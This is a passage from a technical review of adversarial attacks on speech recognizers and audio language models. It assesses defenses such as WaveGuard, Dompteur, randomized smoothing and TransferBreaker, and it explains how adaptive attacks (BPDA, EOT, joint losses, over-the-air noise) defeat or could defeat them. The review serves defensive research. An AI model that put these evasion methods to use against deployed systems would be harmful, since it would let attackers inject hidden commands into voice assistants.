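$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c_1 \cdot \text{CTC-Loss}_1(x+\delta,\,t) + c_2 \cdot \text{CTC-Loss}_2(x+\delta,\,t)$$

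where the subscripts stand for the two versions. This is the obvious thing to try against their cheapest detector, which compares only these two and scored 99.56%. It might not work, and it would be harder against Google and Amazon, whose models are secret. Without this test, the high scores show that existing attacks don't transfer, which is a weaker claim than that the detector is robust.

### A detector borrowed from images

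In *Adversarials−1 in Speech Recognition* (2020), Worzyk, Niewerth and Kramer adapted a detector that two of them had designed for image classifiers. The detector attacks every incoming recording and measures how much the recording changes. Attacks change adversarial examples differently from ordinary speech, so a trained classifier can use six such measurements to tell the two apart.

Worzyk and colleagues tested a detector with DeepSpeech as the recognizer, restricted to ten single words. They made 15,750 adversarial examples with each of two attacks, one by Alzantot and one by Carlini and Wagner. At best, the detector caught 99.9% of adversarial examples and passed 99.8% of ordinary recordings. A further step to recover the original word succeeded for 67.6% of adversarial examples.

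These figures probably overstate the detector's accuracy, even for a non-adaptive test. Worzyk and colleagues trained the detector on examples from the same attacks they used to test it. All the examples came from 1,750 recordings, and since the split into training and test data was random, versions of the same recording probably ended up in both. Worzyk and colleagues call their result better than Zeng's 99.78%, but Zeng and colleagues tested on different recordings, which were of full sentences.

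They also report no attack designed to evade the detector. Such adaptive tests were the norm for new image defenses by then, so in this case the defense was carried over to speech without the testing standard.

### The same design since 2024

By 2024, papers on speech defenses routinely mentioned adaptive attacks. *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues, 2024) notes early on that earlier input transformations are ineffective against adaptive attacks. Its own defense adds a little random noise to the recording to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to turn noise into clean audio in small steps.

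They used Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack against DeepSpeech on 900 sentences and then purified the resulting audio, so the attacks apparently did not account for the purifier. Without the purifier, DeepSpeech output the attacker's exact phrase for 71% to 94% of the sentences, depending on their length, but it never did so with two steps of added noise.

Kühne and colleagues call this a complete defense, but the transcripts were still poor. After purification, the attacked recordings had a character error rate (CER) of 54% to 60% against the speaker's words. The purifier also damaged ordinary speech, raising its CER from 14–22% to 33–35%. A defense that replaced every recording with static would also reduce the attacker's success to zero, so a zero success rate means little on its own.

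They also built a detector that compares the transcripts before and after purification. It caught 94% to 98% of the attacks but raised false alarms on 19% to 24% of ordinary sentences.

An attacker who knew about the purifier could reasonably start by passing gradients through it, since it is a neural network, and using EOT to handle the added randomness. Kühne and colleagues report no such test.

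Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, studied Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes sound as well as text. They made a few seconds of noise that caused the model to output "Hey Qwen", as if a user had called it. The noise worked both as a file and after they played it from a laptop and recorded it on a phone. To test possible defenses, they deliberately chose processing that the attack had not been optimized against.

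Noise reduction failed completely except at its maximum setting, and even then the attack worked 70% of the time with the original file. Compression with EnCodec, a neural network that encodes audio in very few bits, did much better. Across ten combinations of bit rate and recording, the attack worked only with the original file at the highest bit rate, and then only half of the time.

Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew about these defenses could adapt, and their experiments support this. Noise optimized without accounting for playback never worked over the air, but it worked every time when they applied random time shifts, added noise and masked random frequency bands during optimization. The same approach might defeat compression, and other researchers have since attacked neural codecs adaptively.

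*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) includes a general warning in its background section that preprocessing can fail when attackers explicitly account for it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks to robots and similar systems, still lists two older methods, input preprocessing and Zeng's comparison of recognizers, among the defenses for speech recognition.

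### What these tests can establish

A defense that does badly in a non-adaptive test can be rejected without designing a better attack, because an attacker who knows the defense can always reuse the old examples. Rajaratnam's band-pass filter missed 59% of adversarial examples made without knowledge of it, which is enough to reject it as a detector.

More recently, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, placed Kühne's purifier in front of Whisper, a widely used open recognizer, and attacked it with examples made without the purifier. They report that preprocessing defenses often fail against such attacks and that the purifier substantially reduced accuracy on clean speech. Their attacks were untargeted, meaning they aimed only to cause a wrong transcript, so the results don't contradict Kühne's finding that the recognizer never output the attacker's chosen phrase. They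 do show that the purifier can fail against untargeted attacks even when the attacker ignores it.

Good results establish much less. Carlini and colleagues object to non-adaptive evaluations because an attack designed for an undefended model shows almost nothing about what someone could do after studying the defense. Withstanding such attacks is only a minimum requirement for a defense.

One practical argument for testing defenses on a fixed set of adversarial examples is computing time. Zeng and colleagues needed an average of 18 minutes per white-box example and 90 minutes per black-box one. They made 810 of the white-box examples and all 600 black-box ones themselves, which comes to over 1,100 hours. Any number of defenses can then be compared directly on the same set, whereas an adaptive attack has to start again for each defense. Rajaratnam and colleagues add that their field was new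 and badly needed more literature. These are good reasons to begin with a fixed set but weaker reasons to stop there, especially once a defense has passed, because only an adaptive attack can then add much evidence.

A better argument for these tests is that some attackers lack access to the defended model. In that case, an attack that ignores the defense is the realistic threat to test, as long as the paper states this assumption and can explain why the attacker could not do better.

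### When the attacker has only the public model

Many organizations take a public recognizer such as Whisper, train it further on their own recordings, and keep the result private. An attacker can download the public model, make adversarial examples against it, and use them on the private one. Nafez and colleagues tested this transfer attack across three languages and four recognizers, and it raised the average WER of the private models from 16.4% to 92.6%. More private training data hardly helped. In a separate experiment in Polish, the WER under attack was still about 82% after 1,000 hours of training.

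Their defense, TransferBreaker, is a form of adversarial training. Some of its training examples come from attacks on the public model, and others from attacks that combine gradients from the public and private models. A penalty also keeps the private model's internal response to an attacked recording close to the public model's response to the clean one. The defense reduced the average WER under the transfer attack to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for standard adversarial training. Its WER on clean speech was 18.9%, slightly higher than with no defense.

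Nafez and colleagues then gave the attacker more knowledge. An attacker who knows the training procedure can follow it on other data to build a substitute for the private model, and attack that instead. The table gives the WER of models defended with TransferBreaker, where wav2vec2 is another public recognizer:

| What the attacker has | Whisper, Polish | wav2vec2, Polish | Whisper, Portuguese | wav2vec2, Portuguese |
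|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% | 23.9% |
| The public model | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| Also the defense procedure | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| Also the private training data | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| The private model itself | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

On average over the four columns, an attacker with only the public model adds about 9 points to the WER, and one with the private model adds about 41. An attacker who knows the defense procedure but has no access to the private model or its data adds about 28 points, two-thirds of the increase with the private model. Carlini and colleagues' rule that evaluations should assume the attacker knows the defense therefore matters a lot even here, where the model stays secret.

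TransferBreaker's lead over standard adversarial training shrinks in the same way. It is 15 points against an attacker with only the public model and about 2 points against one who also knows the procedure. The two methods are within 0.6 points of each other against an attacker with the private model.

Nafez and colleagues report all of this, which makes their paper a good example of a non-adaptive test used properly. They state which attacker they mainly assume and show how much protection is left if that assumption is wrong. In the first four rows of the table, however, the attacker never queries the private model. That restriction suits a recognizer used only inside a company, but customers of a public transcription service can send it as many recordings as they can afford.

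## WaveGuard: a speech defense tested by the image guidelines

Hussain and colleagues tested WaveGuard against a much better informed attacker, one who knows every setting of both the recognizer and the detector. They set out to follow the 2019 guidelines, so their work shows what the guidelines require for a speech defense and where a careful team can still fall short.

### The detector and its five transformations

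WaveGuard transcribes every recording twice, once as it arrived and once after an audio transformation $g$. If $C$ is the recognizer, the detector raises an alarm when the two transcripts differ by more than a threshold $t$:

$$\text{CER}\big(C(x),\, C(g(x))\big) > t$$

In one example, an attacker altered a recording of "I'm sure I don't know what you're talking about" so that DeepSpeech transcribed it as "browse to evil dot com". After the transformation, DeepSpeech transcribed the speaker's sentence with one letter missing. The two transcripts have almost nothing in common, so the detector flags the recording. The unaltered recording produced the same transcript before and after the transformation.

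WaveGuard works with any recognizer and needs no retraining. The second transcription adds the most computation, but it can run in parallel with the first. On an ordinary processor, the slowest transformation took 0.8 seconds per recording, compared with 2.5 seconds for DeepSpeech.

Three of the transformations are simple. Quantization rounds each audio sample to one of 64 levels. Downsampling keeps 6,000 samples per second instead of 16,000 and fills the gaps by interpolation. Filtering finds the recording's typical frequency and turns down everything above 1.5 times that frequency or below a tenth of it.

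The other two discard the waveform and build a new one from a summary of it. Mel inversion first computes how much energy the speech has at each frequency in each short frame. This leaves out the phase, which records where each sound wave is in its cycle. It then merges the frequencies into 80 bands, spaced to match human hearing. To rebuild the audio, it estimates the energy at each original frequency from the 80 bands, guesses the phase with an iterative method such as the Griffin-Lim algorithm, and converts the result to a waveform.

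Linear predictive coding (LPC) comes from a model of the human voice. The vocal cords produce a buzz or a hiss, and the vocal tract shapes it into speech sounds. LPC describes the shaping by predicting each sample from the $p$ samples before it:

$$x(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k\, x(n-k) + e(n)$$

The coefficients $a_k$ describe the vocal tract, and the remainder $e(n)$ is the buzz or hiss. WaveGuard uses $p=20$ and chooses the coefficients that minimize the remainder in each 25-millisecond window. It then discards the remainder and feeds random noise through the filter instead. A window has 400 samples and overlaps the next by half, so the defense replaces every 200 samples with about 20 numbers.

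Hussain and colleagues expected mel inversion and LPC to be hard to attack. A perturbation can survive mel inversion only if it changes the coarse spectrogram, and LPC only if it changes the apparent shape of the vocal tract. Changes of that size should be hard to hide from a listener.

### Scores against existing attacks

In the first, non-adaptive tests, Hussain and colleagues ran four existing attacks on 100 recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's public speech collection. Across the five transformations, the detector's AUC (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.91 to 1.00.

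WaveGuard's AUC was at least 0.99 for every transformation against Carlini and Wagner's attack and against Qin and colleagues' psychoacoustic attack. Against Qin and colleagues' version that withstands simulated room echoes, the AUC was 0.93 with quantization and 1.00 with the other four transformations, even though that version might be expected to withstand them too.

A universal perturbation, a single fixed noise that garbles the transcript of almost any recording, was the hardest attack to detect. WaveGuard's AUC against it was 0.91 to 0.97. A garbled sentence resembles the true one more than an unrelated command does, so the two transcripts WaveGuard compares differ less.

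### An attack designed for the detector

To beat WaveGuard, a targeted attacker needs both transcripts to match the target phrase $\tau$. Hussain and colleagues therefore gave the attack two CTC losses, one for each transcript:

$$\min_\delta \; c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + c_1\,\ell(x+\delta,\tau) + c_2\,\ell(g(x+\delta),\tau) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

WaveGuard sets $c_1 = c_2 = 1$ because the two losses were of similar size, and does not use the first term in practice. The attack starts from the unaltered recording and takes 5,000 steps, each moving every sample by 10 units on the 16-bit scale. Whenever both transcripts match the target exactly, the attack lowers the distortion limit by a fifth and continues.

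The gradient of the second loss has to pass back through $g$. Hussain and colleagues first tried the simplest form of BPDA, which replaces $g$ with the identity function on the backward pass. This broke quantization and filtering at low distortion. It needed a lot of distortion against downsampling, and did not work at all against mel inversion and LPC. The LPC detector caught every attack even with a distortion limit of 16,000.

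This is probably because mel inversion and LPC preserve the sound of the speech but not the samples. If a pure tone comes back half a cycle late, it sounds the same, but every sample has the opposite sign. A gradient computed on the new waveform then points in the wrong direction for each original sample.

The failure at 16,000 was certainly due to a flaw in the attack, but an evaluator who had stopped there would have reported a perfect defense. The reported loudness figures imply that a typical recording peaked at about 12,500, so the limit would have let the attacker cancel the speech and insert a quiet recording of someone saying the target phrase. The result would be ordinary speech, which the detector is designed to accept.

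Hussain and colleagues also wrote differentiable versions of downsampling, mel inversion and LPC. They used these to compute gradients, while still running the real transformations in the forward pass. For LPC, they fixed the random noise so that the defense and the attack used the same values.

### Results of the adaptive attack

The table gives the results against DeepSpeech, with distortion on the 16-bit scale. The detection accuracy is based on thresholds that Hussain and colleagues set earlier using separate recordings and non-adaptive attacks.

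| Transformation | Limit | Mean distortion | Exact target before transformation | Exact target after transformation | AUC | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 500 | 81 | 100% | – | – | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | 91% | 72% | 0.45 | 50.0% |
| Quantization | 500 | 215 | 100% | 81% | 0.11 | 50.0% |
| Downsampling | 500 | 342 | 100% | 78% | 0.31 | 50.0% |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | 34% | 0% | 0.97 | 95.5% |
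| LPC | 500 | 500 | 43% | 0% | 0.94 | 86.0% |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 53% | 0% | 0.92 | 84.0% |
| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | 72% | 0% | 0.77 | 72.5% |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | 100% | 31% | 0.48 | 50.0% |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | 100% | 73% | 0.21 | 50.0% |

The three simple transformations failed completely. An AUC below 0.5 means attacked recordings looked more consistent than ordinary speech. The perturbation used against filtering was barely larger than the one that fools an undefended recognizer.

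Mel inversion and LPC were much harder to break. Hussain and colleagues call a defense completely broken when its AUC is 0.5 or less, and reaching that point took more than 25 times the distortion that fools the undefended model. The noise was then easy to hear, only 15 to 17 dB quieter than the speech by their peak measure. They recommend mel inversion for products with many ordinary users because it caught the most attacks at very low false alarm rates.

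The detection accuracies suggest that these two defenses fail earlier than the AUC criterion implies. Both had scored 100% against the non-adaptive Carlini and Wagner attack, apparently with the same thresholds and ordinary recordings, so every error in the table should be a missed attack, not a false alarm. If half of the test recordings were adversarial, Mel inversion missed 9% of attacks at a limit of 500 and 32% at 1,000, while LPC missed 28% and 55% at the same limits.

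With LPC at a limit of 1,000, the transcripts before transformation were on average within 1% of the target. So about half of the attacks evaded the detector with the attacker's command nearly or entirely intact. By that standard, LPC's breaking point is closer to 1,000 than to 2,167, although noise at that level is still clearly audible.

### Checking the test against the checklist

The next table compares the adaptive test with the advice of Carlini and colleagues.

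| Advice | What Hussain and colleagues did | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the attacker knows the defense | Gave the attacker everything, including LPC's random noise | Yes |
| Attack the whole defense | Ran the real transformation forward and a differentiable version backward | Yes |
| Release code | Released the defense and the adaptive attack | Yes |
| Check that bigger budgets help | Raised the limit twice, and the AUC fell each time | Yes |
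| Raise the budget until every attack succeeds | Went up to 4,000 | Probably |
| Compare with transfer and random-noise attacks | Ran a transfer attack, reported no random noise | Partly |
| Use targeted and untargeted attacks | Made only the targeted attack adaptive | Partly |
| Tune the attack's settings | Reported one pair of loss weights | No |
| Check that more steps do not help | Reported only 5,000 steps | No |
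| Start from random points | Started from the unaltered recording | No |
| Try a gradient-free attack | Reported none | No |

This record is much better than that of the non-adaptive speech papers, and the items Hussain and colleagues followed include the most important ones.

At 4,000, the attack probably succeeded on all 100 recordings. Every recording gave the exact target before transformation, and a detection accuracy of 50% with no false alarms means that the detector caught none of them. Only 31% of recordings gave the exact target after mel inversion, and 73% after LPC, but the attacker doesn't need an exact match there. The mel detector accepts transcripts that differ by up to 33%, and the LPC detector by up to 38%.

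The results at a distortion limit of 500 are more worrying. A simpler attack made the undefended recognizer write the exact target for every recording, with a mean distortion of only 81. The joint attack, though allowed 500, did so for only 34% of recordings with mel inversion and 43% with LPC, and it never produced the exact target after transformation. Producing the target in both transcripts at once is harder, and perhaps no perturbation under 500 does it. But the results also fit an attack in which reducing one loss kept increasing the other.

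Image researchers Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* why attacks on detectors often fail when they add two losses together. The attack can use up its perturbation budget satisfying one condition by a wide margin while the other remains unmet, a problem the researchers call perturbation waste. Sometimes no fixed weight between the losses suits both the beginning and the end of the search.

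Their simpler remedy is to work on one condition at a time. Adapted to WaveGuard, each step would follow

$$\begin{cases} \nabla_\delta\, \ell(x+\delta,\tau) & \text{if } C(x+\delta) \neq \tau \\ \nabla_\delta\, \ell(g(x+\delta),\tau) & \text{if } C(x+\delta) = \tau \end{cases}$$

The attack would improve the second transcript only while the first was already correct. Their other version also removes the part of each step that would affect the other loss, so that improving one transcript worsens the other less. With these methods they broke four previously unbroken image detectors, reducing the classifiers' accuracy to 0% while the detectors did worse than chance. Against one of the four, the attack success rate was 2% in the original evaluation, and the new attack reached 100% within the same distortion limit.

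Their method appeared in the same year as *WaveGuard*, so it would be unfair to expect Hussain and colleagues to have used it. But trying several values of $c_1$ and $c_2$ was already standard advice and would have taken little effort. Any repeat of this test should try that first.

A gradient-free attack would have checked for a different fault, gradient masking. The differentiable version of mel inversion repeats the Griffin-Lim steps many times, and LPC computes each new sample from earlier ones. Long chains of computation like these are a known cause of gradient masking, though there is no direct evidence that it happened here. A gradient-free search for a whole sentence might fail whether or not gradients were masked, so only a success would be informative.

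Randomness is unlikely to explain LPC's strength. Hussain and colleagues fixed its random values, as the checklist advises, and LPC still caught most attacks at a limit of 500. They therefore tested a version with known noise, but a deployed system could draw fresh noise for each recording, and the attacker would then need EOT.

Hussain and colleagues also measured distortion only by the largest change to any sample. They did not combine the adaptive attack with psychoacoustic hiding, which can make larger changes harder to hear. Such hiding might not help much against mel inversion, because the 80 bands may not preserve a perturbation that listeners cannot hear. Still, a mean distortion of 2,461 is not enough to determine how noticeable the best attack would be.

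The evidence supports ranking mel inversion and LPC as harder to attack than the three simple transformations. It supports the exact margin of 25 times much less strongly, because a few days of tuning the attack might have reduced that margin considerably.

### Are transcripts harder to attack than labels?

Hussain and colleagues conclude more broadly that lessons about input transformations for images do not all carry over to speech. An attacker on an image classifier needs the input $x$ and its transformed version $g(x)$ to get the same wrong label. On a speech recognizer, both versions must produce the intended character at every time step, and each prediction depends on neighbouring frames. They say this is why they needed significant distortion even against simple transformations.

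Their own results don't fit this explanation well. All five transformations protected the same recognizer, and the attacker targeted the same kinds of phrases each time. If matching whole transcripts were the main obstacle, every transformation should have been difficult to beat. But filtering raised the required distortion by only 14%, from 81 to 92. Quantization raised it by a factor of 2.7, downsampling by 4.2, mel inversion by about 30, and LPC by about 27. The difficulty varied with the transformation, so most of it probably comes from how much of the waveform the transformation discards, or from how hard it is to compute useful gradients through it.

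A fair comparison with images would need an image defense that discards as much information as mel inversion does. JPEG compression changes each pixel only slightly, so it is closer to WaveGuard's quantization, which failed.

The argument could be tested more directly by comparing target phrases of different lengths. The attacker's four phrases ranged from "hey google" (10 characters) to "hey google cancel my medical appointment" (40 characters). If long outputs make attacks harder, the longer phrase should need more distortion, and the gap should grow when the attacker has to produce the phrase twice. Hussain and colleagues report only averages over all the phrases, but their attack code could be used to measure the distortion for each one.

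WaveGuard also reports a transfer test, which took perturbations made for the undefended DeepSpeech and amplified them to a distortion of between 1,000 and 8,000. DeepSpeech still transcribed the target phrase, but mel inversion and LPC destroyed it, and the AUC stayed at 0.99. The paper contrasts this with images, where such attacks can transfer to defended models. The test shows that a targeted phrase is fragile when the attacker ignores the defense. But amplifying an existing perturbation is a weak attack, and the adaptive attack broke both defenses at much lower distortion.

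The argument also applies only to targeted attacks. An untargeted attacker can succeed by causing errors anywhere in the sentence, so a longer output gives the attacker more chances. Nafez and colleagues' untargeted examples, for instance, transferred easily from public recognizers to private ones.

### Later tests and attacks

In *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2022) examined whether mel inversion protects a recognizer by itself. They cite WaveGuard as the reason to expect that it would. They used mel inversion to clean the audio rather than to detect attacks, and rebuilt the waveform with a vocoder, a neural network that turns spectrograms into sound. They retrained DeepSpeech 2 on the rebuilt speech and attacked it with 100 steps of untargeted PGD.

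The results depended heavily on the vocoder. At a budget equivalent to about 330 on the 16-bit scale, WER was about 115% for the undefended model, 104% with the melGAN vocoder and 42% with waveGAN. Both vocoders rebuild speech from a mel spectrogram, so reducing the audio to a mel spectrogram was not enough to stop the attack. Mehlman and colleagues suggest that waveGAN may do better because it also takes random noise as input, which makes the gradients vary from step to step. If so, part of its advantage could disappear under EOT.

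This weakens the general claim that perceptual representations are robust, and it makes the lack of an adaptive untargeted attack on WaveGuard more important. It doesn't refute WaveGuard's result, because an attacker who wants any error has an easier task than one who must produce the same phrase twice.

*Catch Me If You Can* (Wu and Rajan, 2021) tested WaveGuard with untargeted attacks. The attacks use the same masking effect as psychoacoustic attacks. They either delete the sounds that louder ones hide or make those sounds as loud as possible while keeping them hidden. The fastest version takes 2.5 seconds per recording and needs no access to the recognizer. On Common Voice recordings, WaveGuard's AUC against four versions of the attack was between 0.52 and 0.56, barely better than guessing.

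These scores are weaker evidence against WaveGuard than they appear. Wu and Rajan count any change in the transcript as a success, and their attacks gave DeepSpeech an average WER of about 40%. Many of the new examples probably fall short of Hussain and colleagues' threshold of half the characters, and a detector that looks for large differences between transcripts will miss small errors. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack outside a defense's stated threat model is useful research but does not break the defense. Wu and Rajan also don't specify which of the five transformations they used, and mel inversion may have done better than the others.

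Wu and Rajan's comparison with Carlini and Wagner's attack is also hard to interpret. WaveGuard's AUC against it was 0.67, whereas Hussain and colleagues had found at least 0.99. This is probably because Wu and Rajan used the slightly wrong transcripts from their own attacks as the target phrases, so the target was often close to what the speaker had said. Even when the transformation restored the true sentence, the transcripts before and after it would have been similar. WaveGuard may therefore have trouble with an attacker who wants a small but important change, such as "lock" to "unlock". Hussain and colleagues could not have detected this with their four unrelated commands.

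Wu and Rajan did not optimize their attack against the detector, so mel inversion and LPC still seem to lack an independent adaptive test. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) suggests one way to build such a test. Its attack changes speech features and uses a vocoder to turn them into sound, instead of adjusting the waveform sample by sample. Mel inversion is designed to remove changes found only in the waveform's fine detail, so an attack that starts from speech features might avoid much of the difficulty that Hussain and colleagues' attack had.

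## Other adaptive tests run by defense authors, 2021 to 2026

*WaveGuard* and *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) each presented a speech defense with an adaptive test at the same security conference in August 2021. The designers of at least five later audio defenses also ran adaptive tests.

These results led some designers to stop claiming that their recognizer can't be fooled. They now claim that fooling it takes noise loud enough for people to hear, so the loudness of an attack matters as much as its success.

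### Dompteur: accepting attacks that people can hear

Psychoacoustic attacks put their noise where louder sounds mask it. Eisenhofer and colleagues reasoned that a recognizer doesn't need sounds that people can't hear, so they filtered these out and retrained Kaldi on what was left. The filter splits a recording into short frames and frequencies and compares the level $S(n,k)$ of each piece with a hearing threshold $H(n,k)$:

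$$T(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S(n,k) \le H(n,k) + \Phi \\ S(n,k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the margin $\Phi$ is 0 dB, the filter removes only sounds that are inaudible according to the thresholds. With larger margins, it also removes faint but audible sounds. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz or above 7,000 Hz.

Eisenhofer and colleagues assume the attacker knows the whole system and may add any amount of noise. They set no limit on the noise because an attacker can always replace the recording with someone speaking the command, and no recognizer can reject that without also rejecting ordinary speech.

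For the adaptive attack, they took Schönherr's earlier attack on Kaldi and passed its gradients through both filters. They ran up to 2,000 steps on each of 50 recordings, always using "send secret financial report" as the target. They did this at four learning rates, which set the size of the steps, and kept the quietest successful attack for each recording. The last column of the table gives the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which compares speech energy with noise energy in 16-millisecond pieces and averages the result in decibels. At 0 dB the noise is as strong as the speech, and below 0 dB it is stronger.

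| System | WER on clean speech | Successful attacks | Mean segmental ratio of the successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, plain attack | 5.9% | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with psychoacoustic hiding | 5.9% | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi=0$ | 6.1% | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi=6$ | 6.5% | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi=9$ | 6.7% | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi=12$ | 7.4% | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
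| Dompteur, $\Phi=14$ | 7.8% | 0 of 50 | – |

The paper's main result is that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.3 dB more noise on average. This is the difference between 8.7 dB and −15.6 dB, so it is based on two successful attacks. At $\Phi=0$, the setting closest to the original idea, the difference is only 5.3 dB. When the attacker started from music instead of speech, $\Phi=0$ gave no measurable protection. All 50 attacks succeeded, at an average of 26.4 dB, compared with 45 of 50 at 23.3 dB for the plain attack on undefended Kaldi.

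The results for large margins probably reflect the attack's limits more than the defense's strength. Deleting the speech altogether counts as a perturbation of 0 dB. Replacing it with an equally loud recording of the command takes about 3 dB more total energy, although the segmental figure also depends on where the pauses fall. The two successes at −15.6 dB are therefore probably much noisier than a simple replacement. The complete failure at $\Phi=14$ can't mean that no attack exists, because a recognizer with a WER of 7.8% on ordinary speech would usually transcribe the spoken command correctly. Under the 2019 checklist, failure with an unlimited budget indicates a broken attack. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that other recordings or targets might work at $\Phi=14$, and they call for new attack strategies.

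Gradient masking is a plausible cause. Whenever the filter sets a sound to zero, the attack also sets that sound's gradient to zero, so it gets no signal that making the sound louder would carry it past the filter. Rounding a photo's brightness causes the same problem, which here affects more of the recording as $\Phi$ grows. An obvious remedy is BPDA, which would compute gradients as if the filter had left the sound in place. Eisenhofer and colleagues instead point to a plot showing that their attack had converged, but an attack also stops improving when its gradients vanish.

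The amount of noise also depends heavily on the attack's settings. Against undefended Kaldi, the plain attack succeeded on all 50 recordings at both the lowest and the highest learning rate, but the mean ratio fell from 5.8 dB at the lowest to −13.7 dB at the highest. The plain attack, as described, has no term that penalizes noise. Since the lowest rate gave the quietest attacks on Kaldi, an even lower one might have made them quieter still.

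Eisenhofer and colleagues also ran a listening test, which is rare in this field. They asked 355 people online to rate the sound quality of attacked recordings next to the clean original and a deliberately noisy version. Listeners could easily tell the attacks on Dompteur from clean recordings and from attacks on Kaldi. The test is good evidence about these recordings, but it can't show that a better attack would also sound bad.

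### Random noise and word-by-word voting

Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, used random noise to drown out the perturbation. An image classifier defended in this way labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Whole transcripts vary too much for such a vote. Olivier and Raj typically got 100 different transcripts from 100 noisy copies of a recording.

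They therefore used ROVER, an older tool that lines up several transcripts and votes on each word. For example, if three noisy copies are transcribed as "burn the kitchen lights off", "turn a kitchen lights off" and "turn the kitchen light off", each transcript has an error, but the vote recovers "turn the kitchen lights off". Their defense votes over 16 copies. One version also retrains the recognizer on noisy speech, while the other leaves it unchanged and cleans the audio with a speech enhancement filter.

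The attacker knows all of this. Olivier and Raj used the simplest form of BPDA for the enhancement filter, and EOT with 16 random draws. For the targeted attack, they used Carlini and Wagner's, which keeps looking for a smaller perturbation after it succeeds, so it is better than Dompteur's attack for measuring how much noise an attacker needs.

The attack still produced the target phrase or something very close to it. On undefended DeepSpeech 2, it needed noise 27 dB below the speech. With MP3 compression as the defense, it needed noise 16 dB below the speech. Against the retrained version with the stronger of two noise settings, the noise was only 8 dB below the speech, and the output was within 6% of the target. That version had a WER of 14% on clean recordings, compared with 8% for the undefended model. Olivier and Raj consider noise hard to hear when it is more than 20 to 25 dB below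 the speech, so by their standard the defense made the attack audible, though they ran no listening test.

Their abstract makes the broader claim that the strongest defense is robust to all attacks that use inaudible noise. Their own untargeted attacks contradict this:

| Noise level | Undefended DeepSpeech 2 | Retrained version with voting |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8% | 14% |
| 35 dB below the speech | 63% | 34% |
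| 30 dB | 89% | 46% |
| 25 dB | 100% | 60% |
| 15 dB | 100% | 100% |

At 25 dB, where the noise should be hard to hear, the defended recognizer's word error rate was 60%. The defense helped, but the results support the abstract's claim only for targeted attacks.

Olivier and Raj checked that averaging gradients, the adaptive part of the attack, made it stronger. At 35 dB, averaging raised the WER from 29% to 34%. They don't report whether more than 16 draws or 50 steps would have raised it further.

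They also proved a guarantee, which is the only way to be certain about attacks that nobody has tried. Suppose that under random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the transcript stays within some chosen WER of a given sentence with probability at least $p$. Then it stays within that WER more than half of the time under any perturbation $\delta$ that satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma z_p$$

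where $z_p$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. For $\sigma = 0.02$ and $p = 0.99$, the limit is about 0.047. A five-second recording with a typical level of 2,000 on the 16-bit scale has a norm of about 17 in the same units, so the guarantee would cover only noise more than 51 dB below the speech. Checking even this would take tens of thousands of transcriptions per sentence, and Olivier and Raj did not attempt it. Between 51 dB and the 8 dB that their targeted attack needed, only better attacks can show how much protection there is.

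### Training a denoiser on adaptive attacks

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) first trained a neural network, called a denoiser, to turn attacked recordings back into clean ones. The attacked recordings used for training were made in advance against the undefended recognizer. Their adaptive attack passed gradients through the denoiser and the recognizer together.

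They then trained the denoiser further on fresh attacks against the combined system, each with 7 steps of PGD. In one version they adjusted both networks, and in the other they froze the recognizer and adjusted only the denoiser. All the defended systems also add a little random noise to the input. The table gives results for targeted attacks at a budget of 0.01, or about 330 on the 16-bit scale:

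| System | Clean WER | WER, 7 steps | WER, 500 steps | WER against the attacker's phrase, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 4.5% | 63.6% | 97.8% | 40.7% |
| Random noise only | 4.7% | 65.7% | 101.4% | 16.4% |
| Noise and original denoiser | 5.0% | 40.6% | 94.1% | 55.4% |
| Both networks trained further | 5.2% | 12.2% | 62.4% | 97.9% |
| Only the denoiser trained further | 5.6% | 10.3% | 25.4% | 100.1% |

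The original denoiser appears to help against a 7-step attack but is nearly useless against a 500-step one. The two versions with further training look almost equal after 7 steps but differ by 37 points after 500. These figures show how misleading a 7-step attack can be, and Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues had relied on one a year earlier.

Even the 500-step attack shows signs of weakness. It missed its target phrase by 40.7% on the undefended recognizer, but by only 16.4% when random noise was added as a defense. With a perturbation budget ten times larger, it still missed by 16.5% on the undefended recognizer, although Carlini and Wagner had forced exact phrases on undefended DeepSpeech every time with much smaller perturbations. The step size may be part of the cause. Joshi and colleagues fixed it at a fifth of the budget, so at the larger budget each step moved samples by about 655 on the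 16-bit scale, which is coarse for an attack that must produce an exact phrase. They also don't mention averaging gradients over the random noise.

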